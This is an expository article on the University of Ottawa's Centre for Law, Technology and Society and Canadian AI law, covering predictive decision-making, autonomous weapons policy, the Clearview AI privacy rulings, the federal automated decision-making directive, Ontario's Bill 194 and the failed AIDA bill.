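# The University of Ottawa Centre for Law, Technology and Society and Canadian AI Law

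## The Centre and Ian Kerr's work on robots and prediction, 2000 to 2019

The University of Ottawa Centre for Law, Technology and Society (the Centre) is a research centre in the university's Faculty of Law. Its members study how law should treat new technology. They have written on robots, privacy and automated decisions since about 2000, and have testified on each of Canada's attempts to regulate AI. They speak for themselves and sometimes disagree with one another.

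The University of Ottawa dates its work in technology law from 2000, and the Centre opened in March 2010. One invited talk at the opening event dealt with ubiquitous tracking, according to the University of Maine's *Onsrud Speaks at Law and Technology Centers*. By October 2025, the Centre had 27 faculty members, 16 associate members from other universities and more than 150 fellows, researchers and students, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping Technology for Society Conference*. The university lists eight of the faculty members as holders of Canada Research Chairs, which are federally funded professorships, and four as holders of its own research chairs.

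The Centre also houses the Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), where lawyers and law students litigate and file policy submissions. The University of Ottawa describes it as Canada's only public interest technology law clinic. A newer programme, the AI + Society Initiative, works on the ethics and regulation of AI under Florian Martin-Bariteau, the law professor who directs the Centre. 3BL Media's *University of Ottawa AI Initiative Investigates Inclusion, Regulation* reported around 2020 that Scotiabank, one of Canada's largest banks, gave the initiative $750,000 over four years. The plans included one postdoctoral fellowship on AI and inclusion and another on AI and regulation. A Scotiabank executive said at the time that industry had a chance to work with regulators on AI policy, so the bank had a stake in the rules the initiative studies.

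### How Canada makes technology law

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking between the federal Parliament and the ten provinces. Parliament controls criminal law, banking, telecommunications and trade across borders. The provinces control "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts, consumer dealings and employment. The constitution assigns AI to neither, so how far Parliament can regulate a company's software is debatable.

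Canada also has separate privacy laws for government and business. The Privacy Act covers federal departments. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament passed in 2000, covers companies' commercial use of personal data. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have similar laws that apply instead to much of the business done within those provinces.

A federal bill becomes a statute once the House of Commons and the Senate pass it and it receives royal assent. Many statutes leave the detail to regulations, which cabinet or a minister can write and change without a new vote in Parliament. A government bill dies if it has not passed when the session of Parliament ends, and the government must start again unless the House agrees to revive it in the next session. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed federal law on private-sector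 AI, died this way in January 2025.

### Acting on forecasts about people

Ian Kerr held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology at Ottawa until his death in August 2019. He had trained in philosophy as well as law, and much of his later work examined what people give up when they delegate decisions to machines.

One form of delegation is to let software forecast what a person will do and then act on the forecast. Kerr and Jessica Earle sorted predictions by purpose in *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption* (2013), an essay for the Stanford Law Review. A consequential prediction tells people what is likely to follow from their own choices, as when a lawyer advises a client how a court would rule. A preferential prediction estimates what someone will like, as Amazon does with books. A preemptive prediction helps someone else, usually a state or a company, decide in advance what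 a person may do. Their examples include software that sets how closely officials supervise a parolee, and employers who search data to find candidates instead of reading résumés.

The essay grew out of Kerr's earlier chapter, *Prediction, Presumption, Preemption*. The chapter started from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised lawyers to look at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. Holmes's bad man uses prediction to avoid the state, whereas in preemptive prediction the state forecasts what he will do.

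Kerr and Earle's case against this begins with the usual order of events in law, in which a person acts, the state alleges an offence and proves it, and punishment follows. When prediction is easy, authorities are tempted to step in earlier, and the companies that sell predictions do best where anyone might be a threat. But an authority that acts on a forecast has no past act to prove. People's safeguards against the state (a hearing, a lawyer, the right to question the evidence, published reasons, an appeal) developed around proof, and they have little to apply to when nobody alleges that anything has happened yet.

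One of their examples is a no-fly list. Before such lists, officials could stop a traveller from boarding only if they had sufficient reason to believe the traveller was committing an offence. If an agency instead scores every traveller on bookings, contacts and past trips, and bars everyone above a threshold, a woman might learn at the check-in desk that she cannot fly. She cannot offer an alibi, because nobody has accused her of an act. If the agency keeps the data and scoring secret, she cannot point out a mistake in them either. Her staying on the ground also does not show whether the forecast was right, so the list looks like a success whether or not she was dangerous.

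A hypothetical example shows how many people could be in her position. If 50 of 50 million travellers were planning an attack, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other travellers would bar 45 attackers and about 5,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred people on the list would be dangerous, even though the system almost never misjudges a traveller.

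A better model would improve that ratio but would not resolve Kerr and Earle's complaint, which is about what institutions may presume. They proposed to look at privacy "with a telescope rather than a microscope". Data protection law, including PIPEDA, focuses on how data is handled, specifically whether the person consented and whether the organisation kept to its stated purpose. An organisation could meet these requirements and still treat someone as a danger, or as a bad debtor because of the apps on their phone. For Kerr and Earle, privacy and due process both serve to limit what others may assume about a person without evidence that the person has had a chance to challenge.

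Courts, however, already act on forecasts. A judge who refuses bail predicts that the accused will flee or offend again, and few people think bail hearings abolish the presumption of innocence. On balance, the comparison supports Kerr and Earle, because an accused person at a bail hearing has a lawyer, hears the grounds and can answer them. Kerr and Earle asked for a similar remedy, that people be able to scrutinize and contest the predictions made about them. Their larger claim, that some assumptions about people should be off limits altogether when important life chances are at stake, is less developed. They did not say which assumptions, and they left the limits to further study.

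### A robot as chief justice

Kerr took the delegation question to We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy. The law professor Michael Froomkin founded it at the University of Miami in 2012, and the University of Ottawa held it in 2020. According to We Robot's *WeRobot 2014 Conference Videos* (2014), a discussant leads each session instead of the author, presenting the paper's main themes and then giving an opinion of it. This format forces people to engage with one another's work. The conference also put lawyers in front of people who build robots. The 2014 programme ranged from legal philosophy to a proposed code of ethics for designers of robots that work around people.

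That year Kerr and Carissima Mathen, a constitutional scholar, presented a thought experiment about John Roberts, the real Chief Justice of the United States. In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, kidnappers wound Roberts in London, and the surgeons who operate on him discover that he is a machine. A robotics company built the robot, gave it no politics, sent it to Harvard Law School and left it alone. Nobody noticed, and the robot, which has written landmark decisions, believes that it is human.

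In the story, lawyers have been citing the rulings for years, and the text of the rulings stays the same when the secret comes out. So if something was missing all along, it must be something other than competence.

Kerr and Mathen (2014) first considered the oath of office, which they thought was the most promising constitutional ground for a challenge. Swearing an oath is making a promise, and a promise requires someone who intends to be bound by it. In their view, a robot programmed to think it is human cannot form the moral intent that gives the oath its force.

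Kerr and Mathen accepted that an AI might be able to perform a judge's duties, but questioned whether it would be following the law or only producing results that fit it. The distinction comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, on whose work they drew. Someone watching a junction from a rooftop can learn to predict that cars stop when the light turns red. The drivers take the red light as a reason to stop, and they blame those who don't. Hart called this the internal point of view. Kerr and Mathen suspected that a robot judge, however accurate, might lack it and only be able to predict outcomes, as the observer does.

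Last, they argued that judges have to justify their decisions to the people who live under them, and that this is a moral task only a member of the community can carry out.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, would accept the robot Roberts as a judge because it easily passes his test. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposed judging AI judges by their written opinions. He argued that society should in principle accept software as a judge if it can regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and engineers can protect it from hacking, even though no human judgment lies behind the text.

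Volokh's argument seriously weakens the points about the oath and about rules. Both depend on what goes on inside the judge, which litigants cannot inspect in a human judge either, and the story is written so that no observation could settle the question. The point about community holds up better, because it concerns a judge's place among other people. A human judge lives under the law that he or she makes and can face criticism, shame and removal from office, whereas a program that a court buys from a vendor is not in that position, however persuasive its opinions. The robot Roberts is in that position, because it has had colleagues and a reputation for decades, so it is a harder case for Kerr and Mathen than any real software would be.

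Their discussant, the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, recalled in *John Roberts* (2014) that he had "demurred" and argued for a canon of avoidance, a joke about courts' habit of avoiding constitutional questions when they can.

### Killer robots and military necessity

With Froomkin and the American scholar Ryan Calo, Kerr then edited *Robot Law* (2016), a collection of legal research on robots that gave a scattered field a common reference. Kerr co-wrote two of its chapters, one with the philosopher and engineer Jason Millar on when people should hand control to a machine that outperforms human experts, and one with Katie Szilagyi on handing machines the decision to kill.

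International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and it allows only the force that a legitimate military aim requires (military necessity). Most of the debate on autonomous weapons is about whether a robot could follow these rules. In *Asleep at the Switch*, Kerr and Szilagyi (2016) asked instead how the use of robots would affect the rules themselves.

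Kerr and Szilagyi argued that what counts as necessary for an army depends partly on what it is able to do, since nobody counts an impossible operation as a necessity. When a new weapon makes an operation possible, commanders can come to see that operation as required, and the law then permits more destruction although nobody has amended a treaty. They called the weapons a "force multiplier of military necessity". In *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies* (2018), they described the same effect as a "normative pull" and blamed regulators' belief in technological neutrality, the idea that a tool carries no values of its own and so the same rules will do for any tool.

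A commander might want to clear a town where some enemy fighters are hiding. If using infantry would mean losing hundreds of soldiers, the commander goes around the town, and its residents are spared a battle. With robots, the commander's side would lose mostly money. Clearing the town now seems realistic, and then necessary, and the commander weighs the advantage of taking it against the civilians who will die.

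Robots could also reduce the force necessary in each encounter. Soldiers sometimes shoot early because they fear for their lives, while a robot can wait until it has reliably identified who is in front of it. Kerr and Szilagyi's argument could still hold, because there might be more encounters even if each one involved less force. Which effect is stronger is a question of fact that legal reasoning alone cannot answer.

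Kerr (2014) had already put the case to newspaper readers in *Keep Killer Robots Fictional*. He reported the proponents' view that robots would fight more ethically than people because they do not tire or seek revenge, and replied that complying with the laws of war requires abilities that robots would not have in the foreseeable future. He also argued that such weapons would be wrong even if they could comply, because they would make it easier to go to war and because delegating the decision to kill crosses a moral line. He asked the Canadian government to adopt a national moratorium, commit to humanitarian law in all work on robot weapons, be open about how it reviews weapons, and take part in the international debate.

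The forecast about ability has held up less well than the rest. The legal scholar Craig Martin wrote in July 2026 that armed forces have arguably already used weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. Their use does not show that such weapons can comply with the law, and Martin (2026) noted in *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* that the International Committee of the Red Cross and a growing number of legal academics doubt that they always can.

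### The 2017 letter and Canada's position

In November 2017, days before a UN meeting in Geneva, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau in *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked Canada to become the 20th country to support a ban on weapons that select targets and kill without "meaningful human control", and to work with other states on a treaty banning them. They cited as a precedent the Ottawa Treaty, the landmine ban that Canada had initiated in 1996.

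Kerr was the only lawyer among the five authors. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had helped to found deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and Rich Sutton and Doina Precup were leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The launch notice, *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*, put the number of signatories at more than 200, and the total later passed 650. Trudeau's government had just invested $125 million in AI research, and the letter carried weight partly because members of the field that stood to gain were calling for a prohibition on one use of their own work.

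The government moved towards their position in 2019, when the foreign minister's mandate included support for a ban on autonomous weapons. The peace research organisation Project Ploughshares called this a welcome shift in *Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority* (2020). It later concluded, in *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*, that the government never carried out the mandate. In March 2022 Canada joined the United States, the United Kingdom and three other countries in proposing principles that appeared to be voluntary. It did not sign a rival proposal from 23 states for limits on certain weapons.

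Martin called Canada's position in July 2026 "studied ambiguity". Canada says it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it has avoided backing negotiations on binding rules and has put no meaningful limits on its military's use of AI. By then more than 70 states supported negotiations on a draft text whose substance, in Martin's reading, closely matches what Canada says it wants.

Those states did not get their negotiations. In November 2026 the UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Canada was not among the seven countries that had proposed negotiating a rulebook. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, reported that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference decides by consensus, so either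 Russia or the United States can veto binding rules there, as Løvold pointed out in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Canadian support would not have changed that. There may be another route, since Canada and its partners concluded the Ottawa Treaty on landmines outside the UN's consensus bodies.

### Jason Millar and ethical engineering

Kerr treated driverless cars differently from weapons. He thought evidence about safety might settle whether people should give up the steering wheel. Millar, who gave expert testimony on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2015 and now holds the Canada Research Chair in Ethical Engineering of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, has worked on questions that the evidence leaves open. In his thought experiment, the tunnel problem, a child falls in front of a driverless car at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and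 the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar mainly asked who should make that choice. An engineer who programs the answer decides for the passenger, much like a doctor who operates without asking the patient. Real accidents seldom involve such a clear choice. When a self-driving Uber killed a woman walking her bicycle in Arizona in 2018, there was no dilemma between two lives, and people argued afterwards about whether the person behind the wheel, the company or the designers were responsible. Millar brought such questions into the design of the machine, when engineers can still change the answer.

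## Facial recognition, smart cities and automated government decisions, 2017 to 2026

Millar's question of who should choose how a machine behaves also came up in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, proposed to write the data rules for a whole neighbourhood. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation that the federal, provincial and city governments had created to develop the port lands, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a 12-acre site called Quayside. The plan included cameras and sensors that would collect data on traffic, cycling and energy use in private homes, according to National Magazine's *Designing data trusts*. Botero Arcila (2025), in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, calls the project the largest of its kind planned in North America or Europe, and the most notable to fail.

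Under Canadian privacy law, a company generally needs people's consent to collect their personal data, but a company with sensors in a street cannot ask every pedestrian. A government does not need consent, though it has to give notice, and voters can remove it. Sidewalk Labs proposed a third arrangement in its master plan of June 2019. It defined a new category, "urban data", as information gathered in the city's physical environment, including streets, parks, places open to the public such as shops, and some private buildings. The category covered both personal and non-personal data, regardless of who collected it.

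A new non-profit body, the Urban Data Trust, would have decided who could collect and use urban data. Applicants would have had to assess the risks of their project, accept conditions and pay a fee. The trust could have audited them afterwards and removed their sensors if they broke the conditions. Its powers would have come from contracts rather than a statute, and despite its name, it would not have been a trust in the legal sense.

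Teresa Scassa, a member of the Centre who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy, sat on Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel but wrote about the plan in her own name. Scassa (2020) argued in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* that a definition based on place was far too broad. The owner of a parking garage would have needed the trust's approval to install security cameras, although privacy law already governed the footage and nobody had a good reason to share it. An environmentalist measuring air quality would also have needed approval, as would the city. If Toronto's elected council had decided to put sensors on lampposts across the city, the trust could have refused to allow them in the district.

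The definition also left out data that planners would want. Sidewalk Labs separated urban data from "transaction data", which people provide when they use a service and the company could keep under its own terms. Images from a camera on a ride-sharing car would count as urban data, but the record of the passenger's trip would not, even though trip records show how people move around a city. In Scassa's view, these problems came from mistakenly treating data as unclaimed land, when somebody has always chosen to capture it and other people already have interests in it. Sidewalk Labs had designed the rules without working them out with those people.

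The garage example is convincing because existing law was adequate there. Sidewalk Labs had found a real gap in the street, where the law was less adequate because consent does not work. Scassa objected mainly to a private company designing the institution, and in a hurry, when the province could have legislated. She did not deny that shared data needs shared rules.

Waterfront Toronto agreed with much of this. It held the project to the original site after Sidewalk Labs had asked for 190 acres, and it took charge of digital governance, according to Communitech's *The Ambitious Venture of Sidewalk Labs*. By the end of October 2019, Sidewalk Labs had agreed to give up the trust and the category of urban data. It abandoned the project on 7 May 2020, citing economic uncertainty early in the pandemic. It had given up the trust six months earlier, so the dispute over data cannot fully explain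 its departure. Residents had campaigned against the plan and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had sued to stop it, while business leaders had urged the city to go ahead. Scassa noted that Ontario has since amended its public-sector privacy law to let bodies outside government manage data from several sources.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, makes software that copies photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, measures each face and converts the measurements into a numerical identifier. When a client, usually a police force, uploads a photograph of someone, the software returns matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), Clearview stores all of this indefinitely, and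 its collection grew from about three billion images in 2017 to 30 billion in 2023. Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reported that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, was a client until 2020.

In early 2020 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia opened a joint investigation of Clearview AI. They first had to decide whether their laws applied to a company based abroad. Canadian courts ask whether a company's activity has a "real and substantial connection" to the place concerned, and the commissioners found that Clearview's did.

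Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, so it relied on the exception for "publicly available" information. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulations describe this exception as covering publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. Clearview argued that any web page open to the public is a publication. The commissioners read the exception narrowly because courts treat privacy statutes as close to constitutional in importance. They also thought social media were different in kind from such publications because people can change or remove what they post.

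The commissioners also applied a separate test, under which a company may use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Courts applying this test consider how sensitive the data is, whether the business need is legitimate, whether the method works, whether a less intrusive one would do, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. Clearview said it gave police a quick and accurate tool for the public good, and that the police were responsible for any resulting harm. The commissioners replied that Clearview's real purpose was commercial. People had posted their pictures for other reasons, the database included children, and the vast majority of those in it would never be connected to a crime.

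The joint report, published in February 2021, found that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. It recommended that the company stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete those it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market. It rejected the other two recommendations as unjustified and said it could not carry them out anyway.

The federal commissioner could not order compliance, but the three provincial commissioners could, and each issued an order. British Columbia's order, issued in December 2021, banned the service in the province and required Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting faces there and delete those it held. The commissioner had noticed that Clearview agreed, after a lawsuit, to take steps to stop collecting Illinois residents' faces and to block searches of them. The company said it could not do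 the same for British Columbia but did not explain why.

### The courts on Clearview

Clearview challenged all three orders. It lost in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in December 2024 and again in the province's Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026. On appeal, it argued that it no longer did business in the province and that its software operated without regard to where people lived. It said that if the law still applied, copying one photograph of one British Columbian would bring a company anywhere in the world under provincial law. The court replied that the case concerned systematic collection on a huge scale, and that a business that depends on gathering faces from everywhere, and says it cannot exclude British Columbia, has a substantial connection to the province.

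On consent and purpose, the judges held that the commissioner's reading of the statute was reasonable. They did not have to decide whether it was the best reading. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in April 2026, and the parties had filed their arguments by early June, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

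In Alberta, Clearview also argued that the privacy rules violated its freedom of expression, and it partly succeeded. McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) reported that Justice Colin Feasby, ruling on 8 May 2025, accepted that copying web pages with a bot can be protected expression when it is part of a process that conveys meaning. He worried mainly about search engines, because Google would need consent from everyone named in its results if the exception to consent covered only publications resembling books and newspapers. He therefore struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, which left "publication" to mean something that a person has intentionally made public.

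Clearview still lost because the reasonable purpose test was unaffected. Feasby compared the two rules to a belt and suspenders, which Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* explains as meaning that loosening one does not remove the other. He found it reasonable to conclude that a permanent commercial database of faces was not an appropriate purpose, and he gave the company 50 days to report on its progress in complying. The Court of Appeal of Alberta scheduled a hearing for 9 October 2026, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021). When the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* compared the cases after the British Columbia appeal, the Quebec courts had ruled only on confidentiality.

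Alberta now relies mainly on the purpose test, which depends heavily on the facts of each case. Scassa thought Feasby might well allow companies to copy the public internet to train generative AI, since so many people now use it. She also saw a weakness in his solution. The Alberta exception still assumes that people supplied the information about themselves, but much of what is online about a person comes from others, including party photographs, gossip and images posted without consent.

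### Who can widen the exception

Scassa had warned Parliament about this exception before the Alberta ruling. Bill C-27, the 2022 federal privacy and AI bill, would have kept PIPEDA's approach, in which the statute exempts publicly available information and regulations define what that means. In October 2023 she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a new privacy tribunal could overturn the commissioners' narrow reading, and that new regulations could easily change it. She wanted the statute itself to bar anyone from harvesting personal data from the internet except in limited circumstances (*Evidence*, 2023).

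Her proposal would have stopped a minister from quietly widening the exception. It would also have made legislators discuss search engines, which are hard to fit into any rule based on consent. But a statute would have been open to the same constitutional challenge that led an Alberta judge to widen the exception.

Scholars disagreed about what should replace consent. Scassa favours an exception for an organisation's "legitimate interest" if it comes with duties to assess and limit the harm to privacy. Brenda McPhail of McMaster University told the same committee that Parliament should remove the version in Bill C-27. She was presenting a submission she had written with Jane Bailey, a law professor at Ottawa, and Jacquelyn Burkell of Western University. McPhail cited a coalition's concern that companies could use the exception to justify and hide intrusive facial recognition. Clearview's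 case supports that concern to some extent, because the company was confident throughout that its interest was legitimate.

Tamir Israel's 2020 report for CIPPIC, *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads*, dealt mainly with border controls, which travellers can't avoid as easily as they can avoid Facebook. It warned that facial recognition systems make more mistakes with some racial groups than with others, and that governments tend to find further uses for a system once they have built it for the border.

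### The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The government makes the decisions at the border and in immigration offices. In 2019, the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It applies to software that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them.

Before a department puts a system into use, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The questions cover the kind of decision, the people it affects, the data and how the software works, and each answer adds points to a risk score. A second set of questions asks what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias. If the department earns at least 80% of the points on the second set, the tool lowers the risk score by 15%. The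 final score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human being |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A human being |

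At every level, the department must publish the assessment, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Outside experts must also review systems at Level II and above, and the Treasury Board itself must approve any Level IV system. The requirements for explaining refusals to the people affected also become stricter as the level rises.

Suppose the immigration department wants software to sort visa applications into simple and difficult ones. A refusal can keep a student out of a university or a parent away from a wedding, so the risk score might come to 55%, which is Level III, and an officer would have to make every final decision. But if the department answers the second set of questions well, the deduction brings the score below 50% and the system drops to Level II, where the Directive would let software decide alone, even though the applicants and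 the consequences of a refusal are the same. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a compliance guide from a Canadian company, uses visa sorting as an example of Level III.

Sorting can affect the outcome even with an officer in charge, because an officer who opens a file already marked "difficult" may look harder for a reason to refuse it. One of the Directive's strengths is that it covers software that only assists officials, but its rule on final decisions does not remove this influence.

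In a 2021 article, Scassa analysed the Directive as an attempt to build administrative law's requirements of fairness and openness into a system before it makes any decisions. The Directive does not bind companies, provinces or municipalities, and the Treasury Board can change it without going to Parliament because it is an internal policy. A person who thinks a department has ignored it can ask the Federal Court to review the decision for unfairness, but has no separate right to damages for the breach. AIDA would not have filled these gaps for federal institutions, because it excluded them.

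Departments also fill in their own questionnaires, and no independent regulator checks the answers. According to Etemad, federal institutions have more than 300 automated decision systems. The Treasury Board amended the Directive in 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply. Because departments assess themselves, the passing of that deadline is weak evidence that those systems comply.

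### Ontario's Bill 194

Ontario chose a statute instead of an internal policy. During the Sidewalk Labs dispute in 2019, Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, had urged the province to modernize its laws and not rely on a company for a solution. Scassa reported that he suggested limits on how much data organizations collect, ethical safeguards, and stronger powers for his office to investigate and issue orders.

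Bill 194 became law on 25 November 2024. Its AI provisions deal with public bodies, which could include hospitals and schools as well as ministries. Bodies covered by the provisions must tell the public about their use of AI, set up a system of accountability and manage the risks. Regulations set out which bodies and uses are covered and what each duty involves. They can also require human oversight or prohibit certain uses.

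Beamish's successor, Patricia Kosseim, asked the legislature to put the basic principles in the statute and provide for independent oversight. Her complaint resembled Scassa's about the "publicly available" exception, since in both cases the statute leaves the important choices to regulations.

Ontario has been slow to make regulations under Bill 194, even though the usual defence of this design is that ministers can update regulations faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which matters when the technology changes every few months. The first regulations came into force on 1 July 2026, more than nineteen months after the bill became law, and there were still none for the AI provisions, according to Etemad. For now, a federal visa applicant has more specific protection from an internal policy than an Ontario hospital patient has from the province's AI statute. Manitoba passed its own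 law on public-sector AI in June 2026.

### AI in courts and law practice

Judges fall outside the Directive because judicial independence prevents the government from telling them how to reach decisions. Karen Eltis, a law professor at Ottawa, and Martin Felsky wrote guidelines for judges, which the Canadian Judicial Council published in 2024. Under these guidelines, a judge may not delegate a decision to a computer program, however capable, because the authority to judge belongs to the person appointed. In practice, this rules out Kerr and Mathen's robot judge.

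Lawyers can also use software to predict how judges will rule. Jena McGill and Amy Salyzyn, who both teach at Ottawa, studied tools that search past rulings for patterns in how individual judges decide. In *Judging by Numbers* (2021), they argued that Canada's legal system should prepare for the effects of these tools. Kerr and Earle thought it harmless to predict the likely results of a person's own choices, and a client who learns that a judge rarely grants a certain request gets this kind of prediction. It becomes less harmless if only wealthy clients can afford it. Also in 2021, Scassa and Martin-Bariteau edited *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, a collection of Canadian scholarship on such questions.

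Court rules have concentrated on the more basic problem of generative AI inventing cases. Since December 2023 the Federal Court has required anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to declare it at the start. The court also promised not to use AI in its judgments without first consulting the public. Ontario's civil courts now require lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite in written arguments are authentic. In May 2025, in *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario judge looked up the cases in a lawyer's argument and found that some did not exist.

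## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 to 2025

The rules for courts and federal departments apply to the people who use AI there, not to the companies that build it. The federal government proposed to regulate those companies on 16 June 2022, when it introduced AIDA as the last of three statutes in Bill C-27. The other two, a consumer privacy act and an act creating a privacy tribunal, came from an earlier bill that had died in 2021, but AIDA was new. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, wrote that it surprised many people because the government had not consulted the public beforehand.

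### How the bill would have worked

AIDA was a form of risk regulation, which makes developers find and reduce likely harms in advance instead of compensating victims afterwards. It covered anyone who designed, developed, supplied or operated an AI system in the course of trade between provinces or countries. Its main duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term the bill did not define.

A company would first have had to assess whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to identify the risks of harm and biased output, take steps to reduce them, monitor whether those steps worked, keep records and publish a description of the system. It would also have had to notify the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry "as soon as feasible" if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

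The minister could demand records when a system might cause harm or biased output. The minister could also order a company to pay for an outside audit and fix the problems it found, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. The law firm BLG (2022) noted that the bill also contained many protections for trade secrets.

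A company that broke these rules faced either an administrative penalty or prosecution, with a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Clause 39 created a more serious offence, mainly for anyone who made a system available knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or who was reckless about that risk. The offence required that the harm or damage actually occur. The maximum fine was $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, and an individual could go to prison for just under five years.

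The bill left most of the detail to regulations, and Scassa called it "almost a regulatory blank cheque". Cabinet would have decided which systems were high-impact, how companies should reduce risks, what counted as material harm and who could act as an auditor. It would also have decided which breaches carried administrative penalties, how large those penalties were and how a company could appeal.

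### Scassa's case for starting again

The government described this design as "agile", a word from software development, where teams release a product, learn from its users and adjust it. Scassa argued that an agile regulator works similarly, for example by letting a few companies try a product under supervision, measuring the results and changing its approach. AIDA created no independent regulator to do this and only moved rule-making from Parliament to the government. The rules might also never take effect. A 2010 anti-spam law gave people a right to sue, but 12 years later the government had still not brought that right into force.

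Scassa also objected to making the minister responsible for enforcement. The minister had a mandate to support the Canadian AI industry, and would write some of the regulations as well as enforce them. The minister could delegate enforcement to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would be a senior official in the same department, whose job was to assist the minister and who would have no security of tenure. An advisory committee could advise the minister, who could choose not to publish its advice.

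She also objected to the definition of harm, which AIDA limited to physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. Under the federal Directive, departments also answer questions about effects on communities and ecosystems.

Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply to a company that uses software to choose whom to interview, and the software picks 100 of the men and 60 of the women. If it had picked women at the same rate as men, 40 more women would have had interviews. But nobody can tell which of the 440 rejected women those 40 are, and an interview is only a chance at a job. No single woman could easily prove an economic loss, even though the totals make the loss to women as a group obvious.

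AIDA treated "biased output" separately from harm and defined it as unjustified adverse treatment of an individual on grounds listed in federal human rights law, such as race or sex. If cabinet had classed hiring software as high-impact, the company would have had to look for bias in this system and reduce it. But the duty to notify the minister depended on material harm to an individual, and clause 39 required even more serious harm, so the pattern might well have triggered neither. Scassa's criticism is strongest on these two provisions and weaker on the duty to reduce risks, though that duty also excluded wider effects she mentioned, such as continued poverty and alienation.

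AIDA excluded federal institutions, as well as any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. It therefore would not have applied to the Department of National Defence, even when the department used AI for civilian tasks. Scassa pointed out that the department had already bought AI to help with hiring, which has nothing to do with combat. The European Union's draft AI Act exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes.

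Scassa accepted that the constitution explained some of the bill's gaps. Parliament cannot regulate how provincial governments run their own affairs, and the drafters had to rely mainly on Parliament's power over interprovincial and international trade. The bill therefore would not have covered a company whose AI business stayed inside one province. AI is also used in fields such as health, transport and finance, which already have regulators. However, Parliament had the constitutional power to create an independent regulator, recognize harm to groups and cover federal departments.

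She recommended that the government scrap AIDA and hold a proper consultation. It could meanwhile work with the provinces on common standards and give more money and power to existing regulators, including the privacy, competition and human rights commissioners.

### Critics who wanted repairs

CIPPIC preferred to amend the bill. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) asked Parliament to extend AIDA to the federal government, define high-impact systems in the statute and give enforcement to an independent regulator. Vivek Krishnamurthy was CIPPIC's director at the time, and Melissa Liauw was a law student there. They noted that the Directive had not prevented the national police from using Clearview AI. Their proposed definition covered systems with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians". They also asked Parliament to write criteria into the statute,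 which was essential to the plan because a small company could not tell from the definition alone whether its product qualified.

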